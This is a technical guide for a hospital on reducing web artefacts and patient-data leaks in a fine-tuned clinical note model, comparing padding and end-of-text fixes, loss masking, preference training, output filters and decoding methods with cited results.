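A consistent opening line, such as "CLINICAL NOTE", gives the model evidence of the register before it writes anything. Branwen's book numbers worked this way for verse. The opening line raises the odds of the fine-tuned register, so a stray cue must be stronger to outweigh it.

The best measurements come from pre-training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* includes a test in which researchers generated 4,096 texts with and without Wikipedia's web address in front, then scored them for toxic language. The address lowered the scores for a model trained with such addresses and, to a lesser extent, for an ordinary model. A short label can therefore steer a model away from some kinds of web text, but the test did not cover signatures or notices.

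In the same project, the researchers excluded the address from the loss because including it slightly worsened later results. They also found that a model trained only on labelled documents did poorly without labels, scoring 28.8% on one set of science questions, compared with 42.7% for a model trained only on ordinary documents. Higuchi and colleagues found that training with labels made it harder for a model to infer the type of document from a short prompt. A hospital that adds an opening marker should therefore use it in every request.

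A fixed closing line, such as "END OF NOTE", could also help. The model would learn to write it after the follow-up plan, and the program that runs the model could stop there. Because the line consists of ordinary words, it would still work if a padding fault kept the model from learning the end-of-text token. This method would take little work to set up, but it is untested.

### Including the end-of-text token in the loss

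Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) report in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* that continuing a model's pre-training improved most of its test scores but reduced its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, by almost half to 25.14. The model often gave the correct answer and then kept writing, because the training program had excluded the end-of-text token from the loss. When the researchers included the token again, without changing the data, the score rose to 66.44, higher than before the extra training.

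The researchers used a general model and counted wrong scores rather than web text, but the same fault would make the hospital's model keep writing after a finished note. With the invented probabilities used earlier, restoring the end-of-text token would remove more than two thirds of the signatures that start at that point, even before fine-tuning made the model stop more reliably.

The remedy is to pad with a token other than the end-of-text token. The experiments in *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* padded with a reserved token where the model had one, and with the unknown-word token in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Each example ended with an end-of-text token that counted towards the loss.

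A fine-tuned model can also have the opposite fault and produce nothing but end-of-text tokens, as one user describes with Gemma 2 on the forum thread *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation*. To catch both faults, one can generate 200 notes and count how many are empty and how many reach the length limit.

Training a model to predict where a text ends may make it worse at handling long texts. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) reports that, when all models were forced to continue to the correct length, those trained to predict an end token did worse than those trained without one on texts longer than the training examples. The models trained with an end token had learned to track length in a way that did not carry over to longer texts. A hospital that needs long discharge summaries should therefore include some in the fine-tuning corpus.

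### Training longer or more fully

Longer fine-tuning moves a model further from web text. When Bethune and colleagues mixed no pre-training text into the fine-tuning data, the loss on pre-training text rose throughout fine-tuning. The loss on held-out fine-tuning text first fell and then rose, because the models began to overfit, memorising their training examples instead of learning general patterns. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, also found that repeating the fine-tuning data too many times raised the loss on held-out text.

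The hospital should therefore train the model until the loss on held-out notes reaches its lowest point. Stopping much earlier leaves more of the base model's web patterns in place for no benefit. Continuing past that point might remove a few more of them but would increase the risk that the model reproduces patients' notes.

Overfitted models can copy long passages of their training data. In *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) deliberately overfitted models by training them 50 times on the same 3,000 examples. Given the start of a story from the training data, the models copied more than 1,100 consecutive characters on average in the worst 5% of cases. A leak of that length from a clinical model would be far more serious than an invented signature.

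Full fine-tuning may also remove more web patterns than LoRA, but it needs much more memory, and the choice of learning rate can reverse the advantage. Collecting new notes is a safer way to train for longer than repeating the same ones.

### Masking personal details

Loss masking keeps chosen tokens in the training text but gives them no weight in the loss. If $m_t$ is 0 for a protected token and 1 for every other token, the program minimises

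$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log P(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

The model can still use the protected tokens as context, but training does not reward it for producing them.

Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, tested loss masking on an email signature. They planted the same invented signature in 100 Enron emails and fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on the corpus for three epochs, with and without the mask. They then generated 100 samples from each model for each of two prompts.

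| Prompt | Signature reproduced without masking | Signature reproduced with masking |
|---|---|---|
| "Best Regards" and the invented name | 100% | 0% |
| A single space | 47% | 0% |

The effect is very large, but with no cases in 100 samples, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The experiment covers one signature in one small model, and the person preparing the data has to know which tokens to protect.

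Masking would not help against artefacts. The hospital's notes contain no signatures to mask, and in a corpus that does contain them, masking could even encourage invented ones. The model would still learn to write "Best regards", but training would not correct its prediction of what comes next, so it might continue with a signature in a format it learned from the web. Deleting each signature and ending the text there avoids this problem. Kosireddy and Lucas counted only copies of the planted signature, so their results do not show whether the masked model wrote other signatures.

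Randomised masked fine-tuning (RMFT), which Joshi and Smith introduced in December 2025, keeps the first occurrence of each email address in the corpus and replaces every later one with an invented address in the same format, so each real address appears only once. For example, a later occurrence of "kay.mann@enron.com" might become "bob.mann@yahoo.org".

| Fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL | Share of addresses leaked | Perplexity on held-out emails |
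|---|---|---|
| Unchanged emails | 0.308% | 6.43 |
| RMFT | 0.049% | 6.80 |
| Headers with repeated addresses removed | 0.084% | 7.96 |

Joshi and Smith report that RMFT reduced leaks by 80.81% and raised perplexity by 5.73%. The averages in the table give a reduction of 84%, perhaps because the researchers calculated the reduction for each saved copy before averaging. The results for GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion weights, were similar.

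RMFT protects real people, but it leaves as many addresses in the fine-tuning corpus as before, so the model still learns to write them. Joshi and Smith counted only output that matched a real address in the corpus, so an invented address would not appear in their results. Removing the headers is better for a model that should write no addresses at all, even though RMFT has the better figures in both columns.

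Downey and colleagues found that differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can influence the weights, reliably prevented the model from memorising the sentences they had planted. It also made the model worse and slowed training. Differential privacy could leave more web patterns in place, because it limits what the model learns from the fine-tuning data without removing what it learned in pre-training.

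### Training a model not to recite

ParaPO targets text that a model memorised in pre-training. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, gave a model the openings of a million web documents and selected the 16,000 passages that it continued most accurately. Another model paraphrased each passage. The researchers then trained the first model to prefer the paraphrase $y$ to the original $x$, by minimising

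$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the model before this training, $\beta$ is a scaling factor, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the paraphrase becomes more probable relative to the original.

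The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B as percentages. For web and book passages, the figure is the share of cases in which the model closely reproduced the next part of a passage when given its opening. The creative-writing figure is the share of 11-grams (runs of 11 consecutive words) that also occur in the Pile.

| Training | Web passages | Book passages | Creative writing | Famous texts recalled on request |
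|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Unlearning a set of books | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 22.1 | 1.8 | 15.0 | 30.0 |

Unlearning trains a model to give chosen texts a low probability. It removed the books from the model's output but had little effect on other text. It would work poorly against artefacts because nobody can list every signature on the web. ParaPO worked on all three kinds of text, but the model lost almost all its ability to quote famous texts on request, and its scores for knowledge, mathematics and reasoning fell by about three to five points.

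Ordinary instruction tuning reduced the copying of web passages almost as much and did not harm quotation, which is a reason to start from a chat model. But the benefit may not last, because later fine-tuning can bring back text that chat training had suppressed.

Chen and colleagues also trained a version that recites only when an instruction permits it. In an instruction-tuned model, this training reduced web copying from 19.9% to 7.6% when the instruction forbade copying, and barely changed the recall of famous texts when the instruction allowed copying. Without the training, an instruction reduced web copying only to 16.0%.

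ParaPO trains a model against reproducing memorised wording, so it should work better on sign-up notices than on email signatures. Notices have fixed wording that the model can learn to avoid, but an invented signature copies no particular text, so the training should do little to prevent it.

The hospital could adapt the method by collecting notes that its model wrongly ended with a signature, cutting the signature from a copy of each, and training the model to prefer the shorter version. This would target the format directly, but it would need several hundred faulty notes and another round of training. No published study appears to have tried it.

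### Mixing web text into the fine-tuning data

Developers often mix general web text into the fine-tuning data to protect a model's other abilities. This also makes the model look less narrowly trained. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes tests on three small models, each fine-tuned on 40,000 documents containing false facts. The researchers added between 4,000 and 80,000 texts from the web corpus C4, and even the smallest amount clearly weakened the traces of fine-tuning in the models' activations. When the data contained as many C4 texts as false documents, an AI agent could no longer reliably work out what the models had learned.

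In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition removed the traces completely, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This decline in learning was smaller in the other two models.

There are good reasons to think that mixing in pre-training text would preserve web artefacts. It removes most of the shift towards the fine-tuning subject that should otherwise make web patterns less likely. It also trains the model directly to predict web text, including any contact details. If the 80,000 C4 texts were typical of the corpus, they contained about 1,700 email addresses and 4,300 phone numbers. Bethune and colleagues' finding that a little pre-training text prevents most forgetting also supports this argument.

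Mixing web text into the fine-tuning data could help a model distinguish it from domain-specific text. The model would train on web pages that begin and end like web pages, alongside clinical notes that stop after the follow-up plan. It could then learn to write signatures only after web text. If the web texts have end-of-text tokens, they also give the model more examples of when to stop.

Mixing web text into the fine-tuning data can also improve performance on the fine-tuning task. Kotha and Liang trained models with 150 million weights on 4 million tokens from a target subject and varied the amount of web text they mixed in. To match the results from the best mixture, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed 1.87 times as much target data for instruction following, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code. The benefit was largest when pre-training had included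 little of the target subject, and pre-training probably includes few private clinical notes. A model that predicts clinical notes better may switch to other kinds of text less often when writing them.

No published study appears to have tested which effect is stronger. A simple test would be to fine-tune the same model on the notes alone, on the notes with ordinary web text, and on the notes with cleaned web text, then count the signatures in several thousand notes from each version. Until someone does this, a hospital that needs only clinical notes has little reason to add web text if its model already learns the notes well. If it does add web text, it should first remove contact details and notices, and put the opening marker only on the clinical notes.

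### Controls during generation

The hospital can also leave the model unchanged and use a stop sequence, a string that ends generation as soon as it appears. A closing line makes a good stop sequence because it has no other use. "Email:" is riskier because it would also cut short a note that gives a pharmacy's email address.

Banning a pattern prevents the model from producing certain tokens or strings but lets it continue writing. Abad and colleagues tested a filter called MemFree, which blocks any run of ten tokens that occurs in the training data. On stories, it reduced the average length of the longest copied passages from over 1,100 characters to about 60, but the models often avoided the filter by adding a space or misspelling a word. With the filter, one pair of models also solved fewer programming problems, about 32% instead of 43%, because small changes broke the code. If the hospital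 banned the @ sign, its model might similarly write "at" and continue with the signature.

Tighter sampling prevents unlikely tokens from starting a signature. In the earlier example, a lower temperature made "Contact" much rarer, and top-p sampling at 0.9 excluded it. However, in Lee and colleagues' experiments, top-k and top-p sampling produced more copies and paraphrases of web text than plain sampling at temperature 1. Once a memorised passage has begun, tighter sampling makes the model more likely to complete it. Low temperatures can also make text repetitive, as Branwen found with poetry.

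An output filter checks the finished note and removes, rewrites or rejects it. Results from general models give a rough idea of how often a filter for contact details would flag a text. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) used pattern rules to search text that models wrote without a set topic. It estimates that social media accounts or email addresses appeared in 0.78% of outputs from Llama models and 0.35% from Qwen models. Many of the links were invented, but one Llama output contained Facebook and Instagram links that worked in January 2026.

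If the hospital's filter flags 4% of notes and the program replaces each flagged note with a new one, 10,000 acceptable notes need about 417 extra attempts, which is a small amount of extra computation. The filter should allow any address that appears in the doctor's request. It should not silently cut text from the middle of a note, because a false alarm could then remove clinical information.

### Combining several models

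Abad and colleagues' CP-Fuse method combines two models fine-tuned on different halves of a corpus. At each step, it calculates next-token probabilities from a weighted combination of both models' log-probabilities. It gives less weight to the model that has assigned the higher probability to the text so far. If one model starts to reproduce a memorised story, the other model, which was not trained on that story, gets more weight and the text diverges from it.

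The method reduced copying from the fine-tuning data. The average length of the longest copied passages fell from 1,316 to 28 characters for one set of stories and from 1,470 to 70 for one set of Python programs. The quality of the stories and code stayed about the same.

CP-Fuse depends on the two models not having memorised the same text. Models fine-tuned on separate halves of the hospital's notes would meet this condition for most patients, but not for web signatures, because both would start from the same base model. Both would then assign a high probability to a signature at the same point, so combining them would not remove it. Two unrelated base models would help with strings that only one has memorised, but both would still have learned from the web what a signature looks like. The method is therefore useful against leaks of patients' notes but probably not against artefacts.

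Contrastive decoding uses the base model as a guide to what the fine-tuned model should avoid. Suppose the hospital's model has finished a note. It gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.30 and "Email" a probability of 0.02, so the odds in favour of ending are 15 to 1. The base model gives them 0.05 and 0.10. With the contrastive formula and a weight of 1, each token's score is the square of its fine-tuned probability divided by its base probability:

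$$\frac{0.30^2 / 0.05}{0.02^2 / 0.10} = \frac{1.8}{0.004} = 450$$

The odds of ending the note rather than adding a signature rise from 15:1 to 450:1. If these were the only two options, a signature would follow one note in 451 instead of one in 16.

Much of this benefit is available without the base model. The method of Brzozowski and colleagues also excludes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability under the fine-tuned model. If ending the text is the most probable option, this cut-off is 0.03, which already excludes "Email". A hospital can apply the same cut-off to the fine-tuned model alone, while contrastive decoding runs two models for every token.

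Contrastive decoding also does harm when the domain needs text that the base model favours. Suppose the hospital uses the model for referral letters, which should end with the clinic's email address. The fine-tuned model gives "Email" a probability of 0.60 and ending 0.30, while the base model gives them 0.80 and 0.05. The fine-tuned model prefers the address by 2 to 1. After the contrast, the odds are

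$$\frac{0.60^2 / 0.80}{0.30^2 / 0.05} = \frac{0.45}{1.8} = \frac{1}{4}$$

The model would now leave the address out of four in five letters. The same effect could suppress the correct name of a rare drug that the base model predicts better than the fine-tuned one, which is a much more dangerous error.

The contrast also strengthens any oddities in the fine-tuning data. Brzozowski and colleagues used it for this purpose, and it brought out the invented Dr. Elena Rodriguez. They trace the calculation to a 2021 method for reducing toxic language, but no published study appears to have tested it against web artefacts.

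### An order of measures for a small model

Before changing anything, the hospital should generate at least 1,000 notes and count the artefacts, so that it can tell whether a measure works. The measures below start with those that take the least work and end with those that need another model or another round of training.

| Order | Measure | What researchers have tested it on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
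| 1 | Use a separate padding token and include the end-of-text token in the loss | Models that do not stop | A few minutes |
| 2 | Remove signatures, headers and leftover markup from the fine-tuning files | Leaks of fine-tuning data | Some hours of checking |
| 3 | Give every note the same opening and closing lines, and stop at the closing line | Opening labels in pre-training; closing lines untested | The opening line must be in every request |
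| 4 | Train until the loss on held-out notes is lowest | Forgetting and overfitting | Some notes kept out of training |
| 5 | Exclude very improbable tokens during generation | Not tested separately on artefacts | Less variety and possibly fewer rare words |
| 6 | Filter the output for contact details and notices | Accuracy of pattern rules on web text | False alarms |
| 7 | Train the model to prefer its own notes with the artefacts removed | A similar method on memorised pre-training text | Another round of training |
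| 8 | Use contrastive decoding | Toxic language and recovery of fine-tuning data | A second model and the loss of some correct text |

The end-of-text token comes first because mistakes with it are common and easy to correct, and they can affect every note. Cleaning the files and adding the markers also come before training, since doing either later means retraining the model. None of these measures guarantees a clean note, so the hospital needs an output filter even if they seem to have worked.

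Preference training and contrastive decoding are worth trying only if artefacts remain too frequent after that. Preference training is the better choice for a clinical model because the hospital can decide which signatures to keep or remove, while contrastive decoding suppresses whatever text is likely under the base model. The table omits loss masking, RMFT and CP-Fuse because they protect details in the fine-tuning data. A hospital worried about leaks of patients' details should consider them separately.
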